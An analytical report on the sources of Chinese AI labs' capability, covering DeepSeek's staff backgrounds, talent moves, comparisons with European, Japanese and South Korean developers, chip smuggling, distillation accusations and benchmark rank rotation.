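Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied DeepSeek's staff for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* covers the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers, from its first language model in January 2024 to R1 a year later. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their publications. It had profiles for 211 of them and institutions for 201.

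| Institutions over the author's career | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in China | 197 | 98% |
| Only in China | 111 | 55% |
| At least one in the United States | 49 | 24% |
| In the United States for five years or more | 9 | 4% |

Of the 49 DeepSeek authors with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. Among universities, Peking University had the most authors (20), followed by Tsinghua (16, or only about 8% of the total), then Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing (10 each). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, had 53 across its branches.

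Thirty-one people worked on all five papers. OpenAlex listed institutions for 28 of them. Half of those 28 had spent time outside China, including eight in the United States. These shares are only slightly higher than those for all the authors.

The Hoover Institution repeated the analysis in June 2026 with two more papers, which raised the number of authors to 356. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. Eighty had American ties.

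These figures are less exact than they look, because OpenAlex can mix up people with the same name. The study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a maker of fuel cells, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. The study also counts Wang Bingxuan among the seven authors who went to the United States and stayed, though Wang worked at DeepSeek and then moved to Tencent. Its average of 61 publications per author also seems high, since White says that most of DeepSeek's staff are in their mid-twenties.

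Such mistakes tend to add foreign institutions to Chinese careers, so the true share of purely domestic careers is probably higher than 55%. But OpenAlex also misses degrees abroad that led to no publication, which inflates the domestic share. The DeepSeek-V3 paper also lists people outside research among its 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. I would trust the finding that about half or more never studied or worked abroad, but not much beyond that.

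### What the labs look for in recruits

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance in June 2026. On average, technical jobs there required at least 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at the leading American labs. Part of the gap arises because Wu, Denain and Ho counted jobs for new graduates, nearly a fifth of the engineering vacancies, as requiring no experience. Among the Chinese vacancies that state a number of years, the average is 3.4.

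The firms want many of the same skills. All six except MiniMax advertised for work on coding models or agents. ByteDance wanted engineers who could speed up models on Nvidia's chips, and in another advertisement it preferred people who knew Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. DeepSeek and MiniMax both sought staff for data centres.

About 93% of the vacancies that give a location are in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Vacancies at leading American labs are also concentrated, with about 85% in San Francisco alone. Close ties between rival labs are normal. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, for example, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic can't build models itself.

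A recruit with a year or two of experience can't bring much from a rival. White found that engineers had mostly learned specialised work, such as building software for reinforcement learning, inside the labs. However, job advertisements show only whom the labs want to hire, and companies usually approach senior researchers directly.

### Who moved, and where

*AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026), which draws mainly on interviews with headhunters, describes three waves of staff movement since 2023. The first came from Baidu, which launched China's first major answer to ChatGPT in March 2023 with a core team of around a hundred algorithm specialists. One headhunter estimated that 70–80% of Baidu's pretraining staff left during 2024 for internet companies such as ByteDance and start-ups including Zhipu and Moonshot. The second wave came in 2025, when two of those start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, cut back their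 own large models and many of their staff went to ByteDance and Tencent. The third wave is still going on and mostly involves specialists in post-training and agents.

Alibaba largely stayed out of the first two waves. It hired most of the Qwen team as new graduates and trained them itself, and between 2023 and 2025 it recruited few experienced people apart from a group from 01.AI.

Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 senior moves among China's large technology companies and AI start-ups in the year to November 2026. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's model team alone, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A few others went to Alibaba to work on reinforcement learning and training systems.

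The table lists the best-known departures from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The DeepSeek entries come mainly from 冯 (2026), *DeepSeek无人创业*, and the Alibaba entries from Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* and Dina (2026), *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*. A dash means the sources give no destination.

| Person | Former role | Date of move | Destination |
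|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek, major contributor to V3 | Nov 2025 | Xiaomi, head of its MiMo models |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek, main author of its first language model | Late 2025 | Tencent |
| Ruan Chong | DeepSeek, core researcher | Jan 2026 | DeepRoute, a self-driving company |
| Hui Binyuan | Alibaba, head of Qwen's coding models | Jan 2026 | Meta |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba, technical lead of Qwen | Mar 2026 | Founded Pragmatik Labs |
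| Yu Bowen | Alibaba, head of Qwen's post-training | Mar 2026 | – |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek, a main author of R1 | Apr 2026 | ByteDance, agents |

None of the six people with a known destination joined another of the five labs. The moves also came too late to explain why four of the labs had already reached similar scores by the end of 2025. The departures from Baidu are a more plausible explanation, because they came before the labs' rise and brought staff to at least two of them. But Baidu itself didn't later come close to the frontier, so its former staff probably brought general experience of training large models rather than a specific method for getting there.

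DeepSeek has kept most of its people. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* reports that ten of nearly 300 contributors had left. The share is higher among the 31 people who worked on all five early papers, at least four of whom have left (Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo).

冯 says that news of departures became rare after DeepSeek raised outside money and gave staff share options. Some people still left quietly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen as departed, though the V4 report had listed both as current staff.

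### What an engineer carries

Papers leave out much of what it takes to make a method work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Often the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered, so they couldn't have written them all down.

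Training a language model involves similar knowledge. A report may give the learning rate and the number of tokens but omit how the lab filtered and ordered its text and what warning signs led engineers to stop a run. An experienced engineer can look at a sudden jump in the error and judge whether it will pass or the run should go back to an earlier copy of the model.

Knowing which experiments failed is also useful, and labs seldom publish their failures. Suppose a lab has 12 possible fixes for a problem, only one of which works, and needs two weeks to test each. Testing them in random order takes 6.5 attempts on average, or 13 weeks. With a recruit who knows the answer, the lab needs only two weeks. A recruit who knows only that eight of the fixes fail leaves four to test, which takes 2.5 attempts on average, or five weeks. Knowing those eight failures therefore saves eight of the 11 weeks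 that knowing the answer would save. If the lab could run all 12 tests at once, the recruit's knowledge would save computing power instead of time.

High pay suggests that rivals value this knowledge. DeepSeek publishes its designs and weights, yet a headhunter told Tech星球 that an offer below 20 million yuan a year (about $2.8 million) would no longer win over one of its core researchers. Some of that money is for general talent rather than knowledge gained at DeepSeek. Press figures can also be too high. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report that Guo could earn an average of 100 million yuan a year, but according to Yicai Global (2026), a ByteDance executive denied online rumours of such a salary.

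DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that keeping the team stable is the one interest the company can't compromise on. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, quotes him as saying that money and other resources are easy to get by comparison. He was speaking to investors, who might otherwise have tempted his staff to start companies.

The departures from Qwen offer a rough test of how much depends on a few people. In KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an investor predicted a delay of six months to a year if Lin's group left. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max seven weeks later, but that model was probably well advanced when Lin resigned. By August Alibaba had released Qwen 3.8-Max, which 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026) describes as its largest and most capable model. These dates show no sign of the predicted delay. Most of the team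 may have stayed, though, and nobody knows what Alibaba would have released with Lin still there.

### What shared staff do to the argument

Other companies drew on the same pool of staff as the five labs and fell behind, so access to these people clearly didn't guarantee success. Former Baidu staff made up a considerable part of Baichuan's core algorithm team, according to 徐, but Baichuan gave up general-purpose models for medical ones in 2025. Counting the five labs' successes as one, on the assumption that all five would have failed without this pool, therefore goes too far. It would lower the ratio in the earlier example from 243 to 3.

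Sharing staff also makes the labs' successes less independent of one another, though no less Chinese. Some of the skill came from abroad. Yang did research at Google and Meta, and according to Tech Buzz China (2026), Microsoft's Beijing laboratory jointly supervised Guo's doctorate. Studying or working abroad is lawful, and no American company can later take back the skills a person gains from it.

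It is harder to tell whether staff spread something that one lab had obtained improperly, but they could have spread the practice of distillation. Anthropic says it traced some of the Claude accounts to senior Moonshot employees. Someone who had run such a campaign would know which prompts produced useful training data and how to get accounts, and could repeat it for a new employer without taking any files.

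It is much less likely that staff carried one stolen secret to every lab. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the five labs has the secret and each of the other four independently has a 30% chance of hiring someone who brings it. The chance that at least one of the four gets it is 76%, but the chance that all four do is under 1%. Staff movement is therefore a plausible way for a secret to reach a second or third lab, but a poor explanation for the success of all five.

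There is little public evidence on whether staff who changed labs took secrets with them. Caixin Global reports that Alibaba began arbitration against Zhou Chang, a former technical head of its large-model team, who joined ByteDance in 2024. The case concerned a non-compete agreement, which restricts whom a person may work for, so it isn't evidence that Zhou took secrets, let alone American ones. Press accounts of the other moves mostly cover pay and job titles. Reporters would rarely hear about a stolen recipe, so their silence is weak evidence that none was stolen. There is better evidence against a common secret in the labs' very different designs and training methods, and in the fact that the best-documented senior moves were to employers outside the group.

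### An education system or a small circle

Either a large supply of able graduates or a small circle of experts who move from firm to firm would produce several good labs. The difference matters because a country with a large supply of graduates can replace the people it loses. The following data would help distinguish between the two explanations.

| Data | If the education system matters most | If a small circle matters most |
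|---|---|---|
| Previous jobs of each model's main contributors | Mostly none, or at unrelated employers | Mostly at other leading labs |
| Their research supervisors | Many, across many universities | The same few |
| Timing of a lab's progress | Little connection with who joins | Jumps after particular people arrive |
| Effect of senior departures | Small and brief | Large, with gains at the new employer |

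The available evidence suggests a broad supply of engineers. DeepSeek's authors come from many universities, the labs advertise for people with little experience, and Alibaba trained most of the Qwen team itself. But the people who choose a lab's direction are a much smaller group, and some of them have close ties, as Yang and Tang do.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses public career histories to map how AI workers move between firms in three major markets. Researchers could use the same method to test whether the Chinese labs would still be closely connected without, say, the 50 people who moved between them most often.

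The labs' own author lists would help show when staff joined or left. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, December 2025) lists Guo as a current member of the team, and *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks Guo as departed. Comparing such lists across all five labs would require the names in Chinese characters, since many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. Matching names by their Latin spelling would repeat the mistake that seems to have placed DeepSeek's engineers at Pfizer.

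## Why China has many near-frontier labs and Europe, Japan and South Korea few

Companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea have most of the sources of capability that the Chinese labs share, and can use some of them more freely. They can read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights. They can also pay openly for Claude and ChatGPT, which Chinese companies can't, and buy Nvidia's best chips, which American export rules keep out of China. If these sources were enough to build a near-frontier model, near-frontier labs should be common in all three places. In late 2026 the three had only two plausible candidates between them, Mistral in France and Motif Technologies in South Korea.

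### Where the other developers stand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers most of these developers, but its publisher made the tests much harder during 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored about 50 in August, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, scored only 39 in October. We can therefore compare scores only within one version of the index.

| Version | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
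| August (4.1.1) | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, United States | 63 |
| August | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek, China | About 50 |
| August | Motif 3 | Motif, South Korea | 47 |
| August | Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 |
| August | A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 |
| August | K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG, South Korea | 31 |
| October (4.3.2) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 |
| October | Mistral Large 4, preview | Mistral, France | 38 |
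| November (5.0.1) | Mistral Large 4, final | Mistral, France | 26 |

The August scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), Willison and Edaily, a South Korean news service. The October scores come from 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), and the last is from Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026).

Mistral is Europe's leading developer of language models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) ranks its October model first outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Europe's best lab therefore trails Xiaomi, a Chinese company that mainly makes phones and cars. Mistral itself claims to have the best open model built in the West, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

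The gap looks wider in the newest version of the index. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French news summary, 60% of the tests in this version are private or have secret answers. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while twelve models with published or promised weights each lost 12 to 16 points.

Motif is harder to place. In July a preview of Motif 3 scored 44, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 and behind only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 among open models, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported. Motif estimated that it was three to five months behind the world's leaders. These results suggest it had caught up with the weaker of the five Chinese labs, but not with Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had scored 57. If Downing's ranking included Motif 3, it implies that Mistral has since overtaken Motif.

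Japan is further behind. Edaily reports that Artificial Analysis put South Korea in clear third place after the United States and China, which implies that no Japanese model matched Motif's. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes three Japanese developers. Preferred Networks adapts its PLaMo models for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra relies on interchangeable models from American labs. Rakuten, an online retailer, builds models mainly for Japanese speakers.

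### South Korea's contest and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea's government is running something close to an experiment on what a national programme can achieve. In June 2025 it announced a contest to build a model that wouldn't depend on any foreign lab. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), fifteen groups applied and the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It supplies chips, data and money for recruiting, and eliminates teams about every six months. The programme's total budget is about $350 million.

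Teams had to develop their models in South Korea, from design through pretraining, which ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Finejin reports that the programme aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Around New Year 2026, critics accused three of the five teams of breaking the rule.

Seok-hyun Ko, who runs another South Korean AI start-up, said that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Ko had found a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Unlike most weights, these parameters start at 1 instead of at random values, and they usually stay positive. For two unrelated lists with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected similarity is then about

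m² / (m² + s²)

If *s* is a tenth of *m*, two unrelated models score 0.99. A score that would be strong evidence of copying for an attention matrix is therefore almost no evidence here. Upstage denied copying and opened its training records at a public session (Park, 2026). Ko apologised, according to Digital Today. Huawei never gave a comparable answer to the accusations about Pangu.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 resembled a DeepSeek model in places. The company said the similarity was in the code for running the model and had nothing to do with how it trained the weights.

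Naver had the weakest defence. It acknowledged using the image-processing part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, including the trained weights, but said it had its own version and could swap it in at any time. The government decided that teams could use foreign designs but had to train every component themselves, and in January it disqualified Naver. It also eliminated NC AI, which had finished last. Kan and colleagues point out that the rules had been unclear until after the teams submitted their models.

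Motif won the contest for the vacant place. It had spun out of an infrastructure company in February 2025 and had raised only $17 million. *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프* (서, 2026) reports that 14 of its 31 employees work directly on models. The government lent Motif 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

Motif used a lot of published Chinese work. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose attention combines DeepSeek's latent attention with another published method, and whose multi-token prediction method comes from DeepSeek-V3. Like Kimi K2, the model has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, but it has less than a third of K2's parameters.

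In August 2026 the government eliminated Motif anyway. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full results. Motif scored highest on benchmarks, with 24.6 points out of 40, but lowest with expert judges and users. Users gave it 14.1 points out of 25, compared with 19.1 for SK Telecom. They knew which company had made each model, so familiar names may have had an advantage.

Another possibility is that Motif had tuned its model to the tests. It had bought training data from AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak points on benchmarks and sells data to fix them. Motif's chief executive told iNews24 that the data served to make the model better at agent tasks in general. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. This makes outright cheating unlikely, but a model can still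 be better at the kinds of task in a benchmark than at others, as GLM-5.2 was.

Even with some allowance for tuning, Motif's very small team came close to several Chinese labs by using public designs, purchased data and legally obtained chips. Nobody has shown whether it also trained on American models' outputs. LG and SK Telecom, which are far richer and could read the same papers, scored 12 to 16 points lower. Good public sources can help a lab a great deal, but only if its team is good at using them.

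### Rakuten's version of DeepSeek-V3

In March 2026 Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it had developed under GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry, and called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Users soon noticed that the configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the model's 61 layers and width of 7,168 also matched DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* page lists 671 billion parameters and 256 experts, the same as DeepSeek-V3.

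Rakuten almost certainly gave DeepSeek-V3 further training in Japanese. These matches alone don't prove that it started from DeepSeek's weights, since Mistral Large 3 shares several of the same dimensions. But Mistral says it trains its large models from scratch, whereas Rakuten reportedly said that it had built on the open-source community's work, without naming a base model.

DeepSeek's licence allows developers to adapt its models as long as they keep the licence notice. KOCPC reports that critics accused Rakuten of "license laundering" because it had removed the notice. Adapting a model doesn't show that a developer could have built the original. South Korea's rule would have excluded Rakuten's model.

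### What China has more of

China differs from the other three places in many ways at once. The table compares the main inputs. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Input | China | Europe | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of leading AI researchers, by country of first degree, 2022 | 47% | 12% | – | – |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | $9 billion | $19 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
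| State support | $138 billion venture fund for several technologies | €20 billion planned for AI data centres | ¥10 trillion by 2030 for AI and chips | $350 million for the model contest |
| Share of known computing in large AI clusters, early 2025 | 15% | 5% | Small | – |
| Chips used for one leading model | 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek-V3) | About 4,000 Grace Blackwells (Mistral Large 4) | – | 768 B200s (Motif 3) |
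| Population | 1.4 billion | 450 million (EU) | 123 million | 52 million |
| ChatGPT and Claude officially available | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | SAP, ASML | SoftBank | Samsung, SK, LG, Naver |

The researcher shares come from the think tank MacroPolo and the investment figures from Stanford's AI Index. The cluster shares come from Epoch AI, whose survey covers only a minority of the world's AI chips. The state programmes cover different things over different periods, so their totals aren't comparable.

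The largest measured difference is in the supply of researchers. Chan says that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. That share includes people who studied in China and then left. MacroPolo found that 28% of leading researchers worked in China, still a large share.

European AI companies raised about twice as much start-up funding as Chinese ones in 2024, but this figure leaves out what large companies spend on their own projects. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year, about twice what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors in 2024. Alibaba can afford to lose money on Qwen for years, and Europe has no comparable company. ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, has invested in Mistral, which raised another €3 billion in September 2026.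 SoftBank could have paid for a Japanese lab but put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI instead.

A rich parent company evidently isn't enough either. South Korea has rich technology companies, yet its best model, Motif 3, came from a start-up. Kan and colleagues note that Motif 3 also beat the best open models from Nvidia and from Thinking Machines, an American start-up that had raised $2 billion in its first funding round.

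Chinese labs have a large home market where they don't have to compete with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This protection helps some of them much more than others. Wu and colleagues report that Z.ai earned 90% of its 2025 revenue inside China, mostly by installing models on customers' own computers, and that it seeks government bodies and state-owned companies as customers. MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue abroad, where it has to compete with the American products too.

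The barrier between the two markets also affects where people work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices. Many of the Europeans best able to build a near-frontier model already help build frontier models at these labs, but those models count as American. Similar engineers in Beijing would be more likely to work for Moonshot or Alibaba. Europe therefore lacks near-frontier labs partly because American companies own the labs where many of its best engineers work.

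### The number of attempts

China may also have more successful labs because more of its companies try. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open models, and Wu and colleagues remark that ordinary Chinese companies, such as Meituan, build good models from scratch more often than companies elsewhere. They suggest that competition between provinces, which subsidise local champions, has helped spread the industry across several cities.

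Suppose every serious attempt to build a near-frontier lab has a 30% chance of success in any country. Fifteen attempts in China would produce 4.5 such labs on average. Six attempts in South Korea (the original five teams and Motif) would produce 1.8, with a 42% chance of one or none. With two attempts, Europe would have a 49% chance of having none. The actual pattern looks much like this, so the number of attempts could explain it without Chinese labs having any advantage per attempt, legal or illegal.

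The question then is why so many Chinese companies try to build near-frontier models. Large technology companies and state support help fund the attempts, and the supply of graduates helps staff them. These are all parts of domestic capacity, but illicit transfer could also increase the number of attempts by making each one cheaper.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are one illicit input that several Chinese labs could have in common. Wu and colleagues think the labs often use Chinese chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Their largest training runs must therefore depend mainly on Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented.

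In June 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme described.

Renting chips was less restricted than buying them, because the export rules limited where chips could go more than who could use them remotely. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would be able to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, apparently without breaking American rules. Alibaba's and ByteDance's reported training in South-East Asia may also have complied with those rules. Wu and colleagues found no signs of foreign cloud computing in the labs' job advertisements, but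 companies have little reason to mention it there.

Even a modest smuggling trade could have supplied all five labs with enough chips to pretrain a model like Kimi K2. CNAS's lowest estimate of smuggled chips, split evenly, would give each lab 2,000. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training if it reaches 40% of its rated speed, so 2,000 of them could have repeated Kimi K2's pretraining, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, in 43 days. The labs would need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips any of them has.

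Any number of labs can use the same stolen data or methods, but only one can use a chip at a given moment, so a second lab has to pay for a second chip. Several labs could still depend on the same smugglers, and a crackdown on those smugglers would then hurt them all at once.

However, smuggling can't explain why China is ahead of Europe, because European companies can buy the same chips legally. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its model for roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centres. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than four times what Epoch AI estimates for the leading Chinese models of late 2025. It is also twice what Kimi K3 would have needed if Moonshot had trained it on as much text as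 K2, though Moonshot may well have used more text.

The South Korean case is similar. Motif's 768 B200s have the combined rated speed of about 1,750 H800s, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Smuggled and rented chips may have been essential to some Chinese labs, but they brought those labs closer to what their European and South Korean competitors could order. Something other than access to chips must explain what the Chinese labs did with them.

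### Do Chinese labs distil where others don't dare?

Distillation could explain why China has more near-frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A French or South Korean company that broke this rule on a large scale could lose its access, face a lawsuit and embarrass its investors. A Chinese lab has no official access to lose and little reason to fear an American court. Labs elsewhere may therefore be able to reach the same models but be unwilling to distill them on the same scale.

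The evidence for this difference is one-sided. Anthropic and the American agencies have published accusations against Chinese companies, with some counts, but no figures for anyone else. Companies in other countries may also be training on Claude's answers. A South Korean start-up could do so from an ordinary paid account, with no proxies or false names to attract attention. American companies and officials also have more to gain politically from exposing a Chinese lab than a French one.

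Companies outside China can also lawfully distill from open Chinese models instead, though these are a weaker substitute for agent tasks, where Lambert thought Claude still led in early 2026. Large-scale distillation therefore more plausibly explains the Chinese labs' strength in agent tasks than their general level.

Some people with no motive to flatter the Chinese labs doubt that distillation explains that level. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too good for its performance to "be explained away by distillation or anything like that", according to Axios. His view is more credible because OpenAI has accused Moonshot of distillation, though he gave no measurements.

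Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how much traffic that looks like distillation comes from each country, using one definition for all countries and without naming customers. Researchers could also run the tests of style and self-identification on Mistral's and Motif's models. If those models resembled Claude as much as Kimi does, the legal explanation would be much weaker.

### How far four cases can take the argument

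The four places differ in at least eight ways, and several of these differences go together. A large country, for example, tends to have more graduates, big companies, customers and attempts. No statistical method can separate these factors with only four cases. One new model can also change the comparison, as Motif's did. Before July 2026, South Korea would have appeared to have no near-frontier lab.

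The comparison most weakens the idea that open designs, lawful access to American models and a supply of good chips are enough by themselves to produce many near-frontier labs. Europe and South Korea have had all three, and each has at most one lab near that level. Since both had good chips too, smuggled chips are a poor explanation for China's lead over them. Motif's result is some evidence that a lab with modest resources can come this close without illicit transfer, although the public record doesn't rule out that Motif distilled too.

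China has a large supply of engineers, long-term investment from large companies and a sheltered home market, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. It is also consistent with distillation adding to labs' capability, most effectively in a country that already has many capable labs. In that case, differences in capacity would explain why other countries have fewer labs, and distillation would have put the best Chinese labs a few months ahead of where capacity alone would have.

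South Korea may soon provide a better test. In July 2026 it announced investments of $919 billion in data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts planned by 2029, and in November Nvidia said it would invest in Motif. Kan and colleagues expect much of the new capacity to go to American companies. If South Korean labs get a large share and their number still doesn't grow, it will seem more likely that the country has few labs because it has too few trained people, and less likely that the reason is a shortage of chips and money.

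## Whether changing ranks rule out a single hidden source

Comparing countries can't show whether the Chinese labs had a hidden source, such as a stolen training method or a supply of American models' outputs. Comparing the labs with one another could help, because a source like that should affect their rankings and when their models improve. Four of the five labs have taken turns in the lead since January 2025, which makes some kinds of hidden source much less likely than others.

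### What each kind of source would produce

If only one lab had a valuable secret, it should stay ahead as long as it kept the secret. If all the labs had the same secret, they should improve at about the same time and score close together. If each lab relied on its own work, they should improve at different times and in different skills.

Release schedules make these patterns harder to interpret. Suppose five equally good labs each release a model every five months, with one release each month. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or about 1.2 points a month. If the five labs improve at that pace, the lab with the newest model always leads, the lab with the oldest is almost five points behind, and each lab leads for one month in five. The ranks would rotate this way whether the labs used five separate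 methods or one shared method.

If one lab had a secret worth two extra months of progress, it would lead for two months in every five and tie for the lead in a third month. It would need an advantage of more than four months to lead all the time, so only a large secret would produce a lasting lead. A secret that lifted a weak lab to the level of the others wouldn't show up in the ranks either, because that lab would look like any other competitor.

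### The order of the five labs

The table gives each lab's best score up to each date, with its rank in brackets, from the June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. A dash means the lab had no score yet. Some scores differ by a point or so from those given earlier because Epoch recalculates the scale as it adds data. This edition also includes two MiniMax models.

| End of | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | Z.ai | MiniMax |
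|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 139.7 (1) | 133.4 (2) | – | – | – |
| Jul 2025 | 142.0 (2) | 145.0 (1) | 140.4 (3) | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | 146.6 (1) | 145.0 (3) | 146.1 (2) | 143.8 (4) | – |
| Feb 2026 | 146.6 (4) | 147.0 (3) | 148.4 (1) | 146.5 (5) | 147.2 (2) |
| Apr 2026 | 149.7 (4) | 149.8 (3) | 151.4 (1) | 150.7 (2) | 147.2 (5) |
| Jun 2026 | 149.7 (4) | 153.2 (1) | 151.4 (3) | 152.7 (2) | 147.2 (5) |

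Between R1's release in January 2025 and the end of June 2026, ten models in turn held the highest score among the five labs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each made three, and Z.ai made one. DeepSeek led for 46% of the time, Alibaba for 29%, Moonshot for 22% and Z.ai for 2%.

Among American labs, by contrast, OpenAI's models held the top score on the same index for 91% of that period and Google's for the rest. OpenAI's head start and large supply of computing power can explain its lead without a hidden source, so a lasting lead by one Chinese lab wouldn't have proved theft either.

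Moonshot retook the lead in July with Kimi K3, which Mozilla lists at 158 on Epoch's index. In early December, its Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index (version 1), though Raschka doesn't give the order of the other four labs. Moonshot may have led since July, which would be the longest lead since DeepSeek's in the first half of 2025.

The lead among open-weight models has also changed hands quickly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiniMax-M2 took the lead in October 2025 with 61 points to DeepSeek's 57, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports that Moonshot passed it in early November with 67. The following February, Z.ai's GLM-5 overtook Kimi K2.5 two weeks after K2.5 came out. Moonshot was back on top in April, tied with Xiaomi, and by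 June GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how far two orders agree. For every pair of labs, we check whether the same one is ahead on both dates:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

τ is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. Five labs form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs.

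From February to June 2026, four of the ten pairs of labs kept their order. Moonshot stayed ahead of DeepSeek and MiniMax, and Alibaba stayed ahead of DeepSeek and Z.ai. The other six pairs swapped, so τ is (4 − 6) / 10, or −0.2, which means February's order did not help predict June's.

However, five labs are too few to show much. Five labs can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 62 of those would give a τ between −0.2 and 0.2. Even an unusually stable ranking would be hard to recognise, because τ has to reach 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

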